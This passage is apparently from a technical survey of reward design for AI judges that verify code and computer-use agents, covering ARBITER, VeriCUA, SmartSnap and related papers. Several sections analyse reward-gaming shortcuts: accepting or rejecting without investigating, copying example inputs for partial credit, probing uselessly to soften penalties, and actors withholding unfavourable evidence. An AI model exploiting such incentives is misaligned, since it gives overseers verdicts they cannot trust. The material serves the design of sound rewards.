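OpenReward earned its bonus for running the expected search, whatever the search found. An evidence reward is instead given for a finding that can be checked. Competitive programming suits this well because a judge can supply an input that should trigger a suspected bug, and a server can run the program on it. Deng and colleagues based most of ARBITER's reward on such inputs, after the same model had almost stopped running code when rewarded only for its verdicts.

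### A verdict, a diagnosis and a failing input

ARBITER reads a problem statement and one program of unknown quality, tests the program in its sandbox, and ends its investigation by submitting three things:

- **A verdict.** This is either "accepted" or one of five kinds of failure: wrong answer, too slow, too much memory, a crash, or code that does not compile.
- **A diagnosis.** The judge explains the suspected bug in words.
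- **A generator.** This is a short Python program that prints one input on which the judged program should fail. The judge leaves it empty if it accepts the program or reports that the code does not compile.

An external checker then gets the outcome label from the official tests and checks the counterexample. It runs the generator, if there is one, to produce the input. A small program called a validator tests whether the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The checker then runs the judged program and a reference solution on the input. The counterexample succeeds if the input is valid and the judged program crashes, exceeds a limit or gives an unacceptable answer.

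The judge cannot see the official tests, the reference solution, the validator, or the code that compares outputs. It also doesn't learn during the rollout whether its final input worked. To know that an output is wrong, it has to work out the right one itself, often by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its output with the judged program's on many small cases.

### What each step earns

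For a faulty program, the reward builds up in steps:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The judge rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| The judge named the right kind of failure | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **1.00** |

Accepting a correct program earns the full reward of 1.00 immediately. Breaking a program that the official tests passed earns a bonus of 0.10, so the judge gets more reward for exposing a missed bug than for agreeing with the tests. The diagnosis earns no reward, but one longer than 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.05.

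One faulty program from Deng and colleagues' experiments needs to know who owned a node before an update, but looks up the owner only after making the update. On a case with five cows, it prints "0 0 0" instead of "2 0 0". Here is what four invented rollouts on this program would earn:

| What the judge submits | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Accepted" | 0 | −0.31 |
| "Wrong answer", with a generator that crashes | 0.05 | −0.26 |
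| "Wrong answer", with a legal input that the program handles correctly | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "Wrong answer", with the five-cow input | 1.00 | +0.69 |

These advantages are smaller than in earlier examples because ARBITER's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. This matters when rewards come in steps. If the fourth rollout had also submitted a harmless input, the rewards would be 0, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20, and the best rollouts would have an advantage of only +0.09, which is enough to teach the judge to write legal inputs before it can find bugs. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise that advantage to +0.98, and training would push towards harmless inputs as hard as it normally pushes towards a real success.

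### Only one verdict can be proved

A legal input that breaks a program proves the program is faulty, but failing to find one proves very little, since the judge may have tried the wrong inputs. The official tests have the same limitation. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Problem Solving*, which introduced UOJ-Bench, that the best models found errors in more than 5% of the full-score submissions they examined, across roughly 30 problems.

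ARBITER's reward therefore requires evidence for a rejection but not for an acceptance. In one case, the judge assessed a correct program that tracks sums over a grid. It compared the program with a brute-force solution on 100,000 random tests, calculated the maximum number of operations it could need, and timed it on a large input before accepting it. The judge earned 1.00, but a rollout that accepted the program without running anything would also have earned 1.00.

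A judge can earn some reward without investigating. In the training set, 15% of programs are correct, so accepting everything earns 0.15 on average. Rejecting everything without a generator earns 0.05 on each of the other 85%, or about 0.04 on average. A judge can do better by copying an example input from the problem statement. Because the example is legal, the judge earns 0.20 on each faulty program, even if the program handles the input correctly.

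Deng and colleagues don't say whether a judge also gets the 0.05 and 0.10 for its generator when it wrongly rejects a correct program. This strategy earns 0.19 if the judge gets them and 0.17 if it doesn't.

| Strategy | Verdict-only reward | ARBITER's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reject everything, no generator | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Reject everything, copying an example input | 0.85 | 0.17 or 0.19 |
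| Investigate as well as the untrained model does on hard problems | 0.76 | At least 0.46 |

The calculation leaves out the roughly 4% of training programs that do not compile, for which the judge needs no generator. It also leaves out programs that would fail on the copied example, which would raise the third row a little. If the judge can earn the 0.05 for naming the kind of failure even without a working input, always answering "wrong answer" would add another 0.025.

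The main result still holds. Under a verdict-only reward, rejecting everything earns more than investigating hard problems. Under ARBITER's reward, investigating earns more than twice as much as any of these shortcuts, with the balance of labels unchanged.

The asymmetry still affects what the judge should do when a search turns up nothing. Suppose it then believes that the program is correct with probability $p$. Accepting earns $p$ on average, and rejecting with a harmless input earns $0.20(1-p)$. Accepting is better when

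$$p > 0.20(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

(If wrong rejections also earn the generator credits, the threshold is 0.19.) A judge without a counterexample should therefore accept a program even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that the program is faulty, because accepting has the higher expected reward. Before any investigation, $p$ is 0.15, just under the threshold, so if the program passes one or two tests, that could be enough to make the judge accept it.

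### What training achieved

Deng and colleagues measured how often each judge broke a faulty program and, on USACO-Judge, how often its verdict was right. They also estimated the cost of each judge's output. Of the models, only ARBITER had special training for this task.

| Judge | Tools | Faulty programs broken | Verdicts correct | Output cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | 16.1% | 65.1% | $0.001 |
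| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 40.61% | 71.41% | $0.006 |
| ARBITER, trained from the same model | Yes | 62.67% | 87.41% | $0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 57.8% | 83.2% | $0.030 |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 66.3% | 84.7% | $0.255 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 75.7% | 86.1% | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 81.5% | 91.9% | $0.29 |

Tools improved the starting model, and training improved it further by about the same amount. Verdicts improved by 16 points even though a correct rejection alone gets a reward of only 0.05, so learning to find failing inputs seems to have made the judge better at telling whether a program works.

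Three larger models still found more counterexamples than ARBITER, in a single response and without running any code. A strong enough model can often work out from the source code which input will break a program. Deng and colleagues did not test those three with tools. Access to tools might have widened their lead, since it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 31.3% to 57.8%. ARBITER is much cheaper, though. GPT-5.5's output costs about 65 times as much per program as ARBITER's, and Claude Opus 4.8's costs about 250 times as much.

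Training made the judge look for counterexamples more often and find them more reliably. On the hard USACO-Judge problems, the untrained model submitted a generator for 70% of faulty programs, and 66% of those attempts succeeded. For ARBITER, the figures were 92% and 86%. The two improvements contributed about equally to raising the share of faulty programs broken from 46% to 79%. ARBITER also accepted a larger share of the correct programs, so it was not simply rejecting more often.

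The judge also broadened its search. On these problems, 88% of the untrained model's successful counterexamples made the program give a wrong answer, compared with 65% of ARBITER's. Another 30% of ARBITER's made the program run out of time. ARBITER submitted very large inputs more often, but took only slightly more turns than the untrained model, 17.8 compared with 16.2.

ARBITER's evidence is weakest for the subtlest bugs. Among the UOJ-Bench programs that had passed the standard tests, it rejected 83% but found a working counterexample for only 51%. It therefore rejected about a third of the programs correctly but without a working counterexample. Every program in that set is faulty, so ARBITER could have been right about that third simply because it tends to reject programs.

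### Making false accepts costly

Under the standard reward, a judge gets 0 for wrongly accepting a program, only slightly less than the reward for rejecting it without evidence. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each false accept. By the earlier calculation, this raises the threshold probability of correctness, above which accepting has the higher expected reward, from less than 0.20 to between 0.41 and 0.45.

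They compared two otherwise identical runs after 80 training steps. On the 630 programs for hard problems, of which 210 are correct, their precision and recall figures work out as follows:

| Penalty for a false accept | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 420 | 161 of 210 |
| 0.5 | 31 of 420 | 132 of 210 |

The penalty prevented 15 false accepts but also 29 correct ones. This could still be worthwhile where a false accept does much more harm than a false reject, such as when an acceptance ends the search for a repair.

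The final ARBITER was trained without a penalty. On the same problems, it accepted about 7% of faulty programs and 67% of correct ones, slightly better on both counts than the penalised run at step 80. Better searching thus reduced false accepts without a penalty, though the penalised run might also have improved with more training.

### Does a failing input show that the judge found the bug?

The reward does not depend on the diagnosis, so a judge could break a program by luck and explain the failure wrongly. To see how often this happens, three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses of programs written by GPT-OSS-120B. They could consult the official score and, when there was one, the first failing test.

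They found 332 diagnoses correct, 65 incorrect and three too vague to be useful. The 83% success rate includes 169 diagnoses of correct programs, which had no bugs to explain. ARBITER's bug reports were correct about 71% of the time.

More than half of the errors were false alarms, in which 37 diagnoses described a bug in a program that had full marks and that no counterexample broke. Another 21 explained how a program would misbehave when run, although it did not compile. The judge could have discovered this with one command in its sandbox. Compile errors were rare in its training set, so missing them lost the judge reward on only a few cases.

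Among programs that compiled, the submitted input made the program fail for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. Such an input is therefore a good but imperfect sign of a correct diagnosis. More than a quarter of the correct diagnoses would have earned only partial credit in training because the input did not trigger the bug.

Of the 163 correct bug diagnoses, 82% pointed to the responsible code and 54% also described the right behaviour. The judge learned to be this specific without any reward for the quality of its explanations, although the instruction to explain the bug and the starting model's own skill presumably account for much of it. The audit did not include the untrained model.

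The programmers' first labels agreed on all 400 diagnoses, which is unusual for judgments of written explanations. Having the official results probably made many cases easy. All the programs came from one model, so the accuracy may differ for other models' bugs.

### Finding an input that separates two programs

ARBITER's checker needs a correct solution to compare with. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, do without one when they score an input. Their judge receives a problem and two programs, $C_a$ and $C_b$, and writes a generator for an input $x$ on which their outputs differ:

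$$r(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x \text{ is illegal or there is no generator} \\ 0 & \text{if } C_a \text{ and } C_b \text{ give the same output} \\ 1 & \text{if their outputs differ} \end{cases}$$

Every training pair has at least one input that separates the programs, so the judge never gains by giving up. Because it gives no verdict, it cannot earn an easy reward by accepting a program, as ARBITER can, but it also gets no practice in deciding that a program is good enough.

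A difference in output also doesn't show which program is wrong. In one example, two programs had to remove neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list to maximise the total of the differences within the pairs. Both had passed the official tests, but on a seven-number list from the judge, one printed 159 and the other 167. Showing that 167 is wrong takes a separate argument that no allowed sequence of removals reaches it. If both programs had made the same mistake, no input would have made their outputs differ.

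Ma and colleagues make that decision by vote. They run all the candidate programs on each input, group those with matching outputs, and give a vote to every program in the largest group. They then select the program with the most votes. The table shows how often the selected program was correct when Qwen3-30B generated 64 programs per problem.

| Selection method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
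|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a program at random | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Vote on the trained judge's inputs | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

The paper's headline gains of up to 10 to 15 points are measured against picking at random. The gain over using random inputs, which requires no trained judge, is 0.8 to 6.3 points. Both methods used 512 inputs per problem, but the trained method used more computation because the judge ran a whole investigation to produce each one.

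The vote can work even when most programs are wrong, if they are wrong in different ways. On OJBench's hard problems, only 9.9% of the programs written by a larger Qwen3 model were correct, yet voting on the judge's inputs chose a correct program 44.0% of the time, compared with 24.7% for random inputs.

Training seems to have mattered more than size. With 64 inputs per problem, the trained judge selected a correct program for 47.3% of OJBench problems, while untrained Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters both reached about 43%. The trained judge had first learned to imitate about 60,000 successful investigations by the larger Qwen3 model, then trained with GRPO. Ma and colleagues show that it found more separating inputs as reinforcement learning progressed, but they do not report how well it would select programs after imitation alone.

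### When the actor gathers the evidence

The software on a phone may have changed state by the time a judge checks it. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks the actor to prove its own success while it still has access. After finishing a task, the actor submits a few of its own steps as evidence, each consisting of an action and the screen that followed. It picks them by number from the record, so it cannot invent or rewrite them.

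The actor may also take extra steps just to produce better evidence. For example, after installing a browser extension, it can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar, because the confirmation box disappearing is weak evidence that the installation worked.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, is passive and reads only the exhibits. The actor receives 0.2 if the exhibits are relevant, even if they show that it failed, and another 0.8 if the judge finds in at least two of three readings that they prove success. Output in the wrong format lowers the reward by 1.0, and submitting many exhibits also lowers it.

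The table gives success rates on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks. Before reinforcement learning, each actor imitated runs by two larger models that had completed tasks and submitted evidence.

| Actor | Prompted only | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
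| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The largest gain, 26 points, includes the effect of imitation. Reinforcement learning alone added between 0.3 and 9.4 points. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from gathering evidence, because Cai and colleagues did not train an actor with rewards from a judge that read the whole run. Another language model scored the final results, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the one that supplied the rewards.

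The actors ended up submitting about 1.5 exhibits per task. This leaves the judge little to review, but it also lets an actor withhold evidence. The actor that recorded three videos when asked for one could submit a screen showing one new video and leave out the other two. Cai and colleagues tell the judge to assume that anything missing from the exhibits did not happen. This protects against crediting an actor for a success it hasn't proved, but it would favour the actor here, because the judge would assume that there were no extra videos.

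Genuine-looking evidence can also fool a model that scores it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested this with 24 reports on changes to computer networks. Each report had one visible defect planted in it, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two small GPT models accepted all 24. A rule-based checker rejected them all, but its rules were written for exactly those kinds of defect.

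### Where else is evidence cheap to check?

ARBITER's evidence is easy to check only after someone has done the preparatory work. The published dataset, *USACO Judge*, contains a validator and a reference solution for each problem, plus the custom output checkers. The validators are only roughly 300 to 1,400 characters long, but people had to write one for each of the 39 problems. Because this training needs reference solutions, it is also limited to problems that someone has already solved.

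That limit does not always apply in mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find counterexamples in algebra and number theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a small checking program for each statement. Of the 3,506 records used for reinforcement learning, 2,318 had a working checker but no confirmed counterexample, and the model could still earn rewards on them. An audit of the model's outputs found no errors caused by a faulty checker. The method works only for statements that a concrete example can refute, which excludes most mistakes in a written proof.

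In formal logic, the easily checked evidence can support acceptance instead. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises. A proof checker can confirm the model's proof when it answers yes, but when it answers no, the lack of a proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, so the reward has to rely on the label. A judge trained this way would have the opposite bias to ARBITER's, since it could say no without evidence but would need a proof to earn full reward for a yes.

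The same kind of proof is possible for software that has a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a model with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against such a specification. One training run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, so the check is practical at scale. The reward also gives partial credit for code that builds but fails verification, and the paper warns that the reward can rise without progress on the original tasks. The same could happen with ARBITER's credit for legal inputs, which is a good reason to report broken programs separately.

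Ordinary software tasks rarely have a formal specification, but some state a condition that a command can test. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a terminal task in which the benchmark had rewarded an implementation that violated a condition stated in the task's instructions. The judge saved a counterexample that anyone could rerun. This judge relied on prompts alone, without training, but a trainer could reward such a finding in much the same way as ARBITER's findings.

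In computer-use tasks, a command can easily confirm that a file exists or that a setting has a certain value. It is harder to determine whether that is what the user asked for. A reward for true findings would have gone to the judge that found the image flip in the undo history, even though the actor never saved the image.

Long factual answers pose a similar problem. A script can confirm that a quotation appears in a source, but usually only a person or another model can decide whether the quotation contradicts the answer. If a model decides, the judge can earn reward by persuading that model, even when the quotation does not contradict the answer.

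## How does a judge learn what to check and when to stop?

ARBITER's reward works because a server can run the failing input that the judge submits. Desktop tasks rarely offer such decisive evidence, since a finding can be true without showing whether the actor did what the user asked. Wang and colleagues' *VeriCUA* (unrelated to Google's prompted system of the same name) therefore rewards its judge for correct verdicts, not for findings, and the amount depends on whether the judge inspected the machine first. The judge has to learn both what to check and when it has seen enough from that single reward.

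### A judge that asks and a probe that looks

VeriCUA divides the work between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge reads the task, the list of the actor's actions and the last few screenshots. It writes three to five checks, each a condition that must hold if the actor succeeded, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It passes the run if all the checks are satisfied and fails it if any is violated. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved checks to the probe, which operates the live machine.

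The probe has 15 steps to click, scroll and open menus, and is instructed not to change anything. It returns a new status for each check it could settle, with a screenshot as evidence. The judge then gives a verdict or sends the probe out a second and last time. The judge must adopt each status the probe reports unless a screenshot plainly contradicts it.

Training updates only the judge and leaves the probe's parameters fixed, so any improvement has to come from better checks or better decisions about when to use them. The trained judge also works with smaller probes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the standard 35-billion-parameter probe with 9-billion and 4-billion versions, the judge's accuracy on desktop tasks stayed between 82.0% and 82.7%.

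In one of their examples, an actor had to add speaker notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, asked the probe to compare every slide with the planned notes, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge asked the probe to look for a slide with no notes. The probe found one, and the judge marked the run as failed. The trained judge's check was better because one slide without notes refutes the claim that every slide has them, while confirming the claim would have meant looking at all of them.

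A check also has to direct the probe to the right place. In another case, the judge had to determine whether a feature called Presenter Console was off, which no recorded screenshot showed. When the check stated only that condition, the probe spent nine steps without finding the setting. The trained judge's check also included the menu path, Tools and then Options, and the probe reached the setting in two steps.

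### One attempt at each state

GRPO compares several rollouts on the same input. ARBITER can use 16 rollouts per program because testing a program doesn't alter it. A desktop judge, however, starts from whatever state the actor left the machine in. Rerunning the actor's actions may produce a different state even if the screenshots match, because an unsaved edit or a stored setting can differ. The probe's clicks also change the machine, so a second rollout would start from a different state than the first. Wang and colleagues therefore allow one attempt per state. GRPO can't learn from a single rollout, because the mean reward is that rollout's own reward and its advantage is always zero.

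This obstacle is partly due to the extra work required. When Wang and colleagues test judges, they give each attempt a fresh copy of the state by repeating the actor's actions. They use only runs whose outcome and final screenshots stay stable when repeated. The same procedure could supply groups for training, but the trainers would have to repeat the actor's whole run for every rollout and discard the unstable runs.

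VeriCUA instead uses REINFORCE++, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, designed to work with a single rollout per input. (This is a different Hu from the one behind OpenReward.) It compares each reward with those of the whole batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{batch}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{batch}})}$$

Here is an invented batch of four, using VeriCUA's rewards. A real batch would be much larger.

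| State of the machine | What the judge does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message fills the screen | Fails the run at once, correctly | +1.0 | +1.18 |
| The deciding setting is out of sight | Probes and is right | +0.7 | +0.75 |
| Another setting is out of sight | Guesses and is wrong | −0.7 | −1.25 |
| A spreadsheet is hard to interpret | Probes and is wrong | −0.3 | −0.68 |

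The first rollout has the highest advantage, though almost any judge would have got that case right. A batch-wide comparison mixes how well the judge did with how easy the state was. This makes each update noisier, so the judge needs more states to learn the same thing. It doesn't bias training, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged.

It is unclear how much this hurts a tool-using judge. On a chat benchmark, Hu and colleagues' method scored 46.7 with one rollout per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four. They recommend the single-rollout version when it is hard to get several rewards for the same input. For multi-turn tool use, they recommend a variant with groups, because many rollouts are uninformative and subtracting the group's mean helps filter them out. These recommendations conflict for a desktop judge, which uses tools over many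 turns and can't easily get several rewards for the same input.

Other methods correct for difficulty without a group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a running estimate of the model's success on each prompt and subtracts that estimate from the reward. A machine state never recurs, but VeriCUA's training states come from only 280 tasks, so an estimate for each task might work. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict its own future reward before each turn. On simulated household and shopping tasks, it matched Proximal Policy Optimization's success rate with about a quarter less GPU memory. A judge with such a predictor could learn that a screen full of error messages is an easy case.

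### The price of a probe

With a single attempt, there is no second rollout to show whether a correct verdict needed the probe. Wang and colleagues build that information into the reward instead:

| Final verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Probing lowers the judge's reward by 0.3 if its verdict is right and raises it by 0.4 if its verdict is wrong. The number of steps makes no difference, so two rounds of probing change the reward by the same amount as one.

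The paper doesn't work out which decisions these numbers favour, but the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the judge's chance of being right if it stops now and $q$ its chance of being right if it probes first. Leaving unresolved verdicts aside, the expected rewards are

$$\text{stop: } 1.0\,p - 0.7\,(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7$$

$$\text{probe: } 0.7\,q - 0.3\,(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

so probing earns more when

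$$q > 1.7p - 0.4.$$

| Chance of being right without probing | Chance needed with probing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% |
| 90% | More than 100% |

Even a perfect probe, with $q = 1$, is worth using only if $p$ is below about 0.82. A judge that is right 90% of the time on some kind of screen therefore earns more reward by stopping without a probe, even though a probe might have caught the remaining errors. The designers accepted this tradeoff because a trainer needs a verdict on every run and probing is slow.

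The other end of the table shows a flaw. Suppose the probe is useless, so that $q = p$. Probing then still earns more whenever

$$p > 1.7p - 0.4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the judge expects 0.15 from stopping and 0.20 from a probe that gives no information. This happens because probing reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, whether or not the judge probed a sensible place. The range of $p$ where such a probe is favored is narrow for a well-calibrated judge, which is right at least half the time because it can always pick the likelier of two verdicts. For a judge that is often confidently wrong, $p$ can be lower and the incentive to probe stronger.

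Setting the penalty for a wrong verdict to 0.7 in both columns would remove the flaw. Probing would then bring more reward when $q > 1.21p$, which a useless probe never satisfies, and the limit for a perfect probe would stay at 0.82. The discount may still be useful early in training. A judge that cannot yet write good checks gains little from probing, and without some compensation it might stop probing, as Deng and colleagues' judge did under a verdict-only reward.

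Work on similar decisions penalizes checks differently. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) studies when an agent should verify a stored fact before relying on it, and applies a fixed penalty for verifying. A check that could not change the agent's next action loses exactly that amount. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) multiplies the reward for success by a discount that depends on how the agent explored. With a discount of 0.7, a judge would gain from probing only when $0.7q > p$, so a useless probe would again reduce its reward.

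A judge could also estimate the value of a check before making it. *Stop or Clarify?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for fact-checking, without reinforcement learning. The system adds the risk of stopping now to the average benefit of further searches in similar past cases, subtracts a penalty for searching, and searches again if the total is high enough. Dong and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a poor guide by itself, because some doubtful claims stay doubtful however much the system retrieves. But because the score adds risk to benefit, a high enough risk can still trigger a kind of search that has never helped.

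VeriCUA also penalizes an unresolved verdict. If probing leaves the judge without a verdict with probability $u$, the condition becomes $q > 1.7p - 0.4 + 0.7u$. After probing, a wrong guess earns −0.3 and an unresolved verdict earns −1.0, so training discourages abstaining. The trainer gets a verdict on nearly every run but cannot tell which verdicts were guesses.

### What the trained judge gained

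Wang and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with executable outcomes on 414 desktop runs, 100 phone runs and 100 web runs. All the judges in the table used the same loop of checking and probing.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| 4B model, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
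| 4B model, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| 1B model, prompted | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
| 1B model, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

Prompted judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all averaged between 68% and 70%, and showing the larger ones two worked examples made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than scale. The results for each environment support this less clearly. GPT-5.4 beat the prompted 4B judge by eight points on desktop tasks but had no advantage on phones. The trained 4B judge only matched GPT-5.4 on the desktop, the one environment it had trained in, though it used less than half as many probe tokens as GPT-5.4 did when given examples. Most of the trained judge's lead in average score comes from the 100 phone runs.

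Web tasks remain hard. The 4B judge barely improved on them and still gets more than a third wrong. The 1B judge gained much more, almost 22 points, but it started below 50%. This test counts unresolved and unreadable outputs as errors, so some of that gain may come from learning to finish with a verdict.

Most of the 4B judge's improvement came from the cold start, in which it learned to imitate about 1,270 of Kimi-K2.6's investigations. On desktop tasks, this raised its accuracy by 5.68 points, from 73.73% to 79.41%. Reinforcement learning then added 2.59 points, or about 11 of the 414 runs, bringing accuracy to 82.00%. Reinforcement learning helped mainly on runs where the judge used the probe.

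Every trained judge outscored its teacher on average, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that single attempts are enough for a judge to go beyond imitation. On desktop tasks, however, the 4B judge had already passed the 75.85% scored by its teacher, Kimi-K2.6, before reinforcement learning began. This is probably because the cold start kept only investigations that ended in the correct verdict, so the judge never imitated its teacher's failures.

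Letting the judge probe the machine clearly improves its accuracy. The trained 4B judge scored 74.09% with no probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds, and most of the gain came from the first round. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of probing somewhat, because without it, every run the judge would have sent for inspection stays unresolved and counts as wrong, while a forced guess would sometimes have been right.

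The best evidence on the choice of checks comes from 33 desktop runs in which the recording left out the deciding fact but the interface could still reveal it. Wang and colleagues classified what the probe did under each judge:

| Share of probe actions | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Trained 4B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at evidence relevant to the task | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Aimless scrolling or waiting | 16.2% | 5.5% |
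| Returning to something already inspected | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Exploring without reaching useful evidence | 25.4% | 21.7% |

Both judges used the same model as the probe, so the difference comes from the trained judge requesting more useful checks than GPT-5.4. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to training, because the table doesn't include the 4B judge before training or after the cold start alone. The paper also doesn't report a version trained with a verdict-only reward, so the effect of including the probe in the reward is unknown.

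### When investigations get too long

VeriCUA's judge can ask for evidence at most twice, while ARBITER can make up to 30 tool calls and reason at length between them. In one run of 50 training steps, Deng and colleagues found that ARBITER's median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens. The share of rollouts cut off early rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly all of them for exceeding the half-hour time limit. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so a stricter limit on turns would not have helped.

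The way the trainers treat these timeouts may be part of the cause. A rollout that exceeds its token limit gets zero reward, but one that runs out of time is left out of the update, so nothing directly discourages the judge from being slow.

The lost rollouts lowered verdict accuracy, which fell from 74.8% to 57.8% over 100 steps without length control. The share of faulty programs for which ARBITER found a counterexample barely changed, from 59.8% to 60.9%. The judge wrongly accepted fewer faulty programs, which gave it more chances to find a counterexample, but it lost about as many chances to unfinished rollouts.

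Deng and colleagues responded with a penalty of 0.6 on a rollout that meets all of these conditions:

- It earned at least 0.9, so it had essentially succeeded.
- It was longer than the upper quartile of the group's top-scoring rollouts.
- At least a quarter of the group shared the top reward.

The last condition protects rare successes on hard programs. To see how, take groups of 16 in which each success earns 1.00 and each failure 0.20, the reward for a legal but harmless input. ARBITER's training subtracts the group's mean, which gives these advantages:

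| Successes | Short success | Long success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | +0.70 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| 4 of 16 | +0.64 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| 8 of 16 | +0.48 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 16 of 16 | +0.15 | −0.45 | None |

On a hard program, a long investigation that works gets full credit. As the judge masters the program, the same investigation is penalized for its length. A group in which every rollout succeeds would normally produce no update, but with this penalty it trains the judge to use shorter investigations.

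Applying the penalty at every step first helped and then hurt. The median response shrank from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, at which point ARBITER broke 62.3% of the faulty programs. As the penalty continued, the median response shrank to 12,900 tokens. The median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate dropped to 59.1%. By then only 1.1% of rollouts failed to finish, so little waste remained and the judge was cutting useful work. Deng and colleagues therefore applied the penalty for only three periods of 20 steps each, choosing by hand when to start them as the reward stopped rising. The final judge wrote 22% to 33% fewer tokens than the same model before training.

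The penalty could discourage ARBITER from testing correct programs thoroughly. Accepting a correct program earns the top reward of 1.00 whether ARBITER guesses quickly or runs a careful series of tests, but the careful series is more likely to be long and lose 0.6. Deng and colleagues don't report whether ARBITER tested correct programs less thoroughly during the penalised spells.

### Rewarding each decision to continue

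VeriCUA and ARBITER both learn when to stop from a reward given at the end. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) rewards every step instead. Its agents solve visual puzzles and search tasks rather than judging work, but they face the same choice between looking further and answering.

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and doesn't find it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the agent now names cup 4, a reward for the final answer pays in full half the time, and training reinforces the guess. The simulator, however, knows the rules of the game. It can calculate the exact posterior, which is the probability of each possible answer given everything the agent has seen:

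$$P(h \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(h) \times \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(o_k \mid h, a_1, \dots, a_k)$$

Here $h$ is one possibility for the hidden fact, $P(h)$ is its probability before the search, $o_k$ is what the agent saw after its $k$-th action, $a_k$, and $n$ is the number of observations so far. For the cups, the calculation just rules out the ones the agent has looked under.

A program that plans ahead using this posterior acts as the teacher. The agent's reward for a step is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same step. Lifting another cup earns about 0. Naming cup 4 earns −7.42 even if the cylinder is there, because the reward depends on the evidence so far, not on whether the guess is right. The trainer can also form the groups that VeriCUA lacks, because it can sample several next steps from the same point and score them all without carrying any out.

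The method worked well for stopping. It raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points across three models and three sets of tasks, while GRPO with a reward for the final answer lowered it by 1.0 point. The share of answers given before the evidence was sufficient fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

Sin and colleagues could also see why, because the agent listed the answers it still considered possible before each action. Depending on the model and task, untrained models listed several possible answers but gave a final one anyway on 3% to 68% of the turns when the evidence was still insufficient. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of those turns. The lists did not become consistently more accurate, so the agents had mostly learned not to answer while they were still listing several possibilities.

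The trained agents improved by taking more steps, each about as informative as before, rather than by learning to search better. On the puzzles used for training, they chose one of the teacher's preferred steps in 40% of states, compared with 37% for the untrained agents. On one of the new sets, the figures were 53% and 52%.

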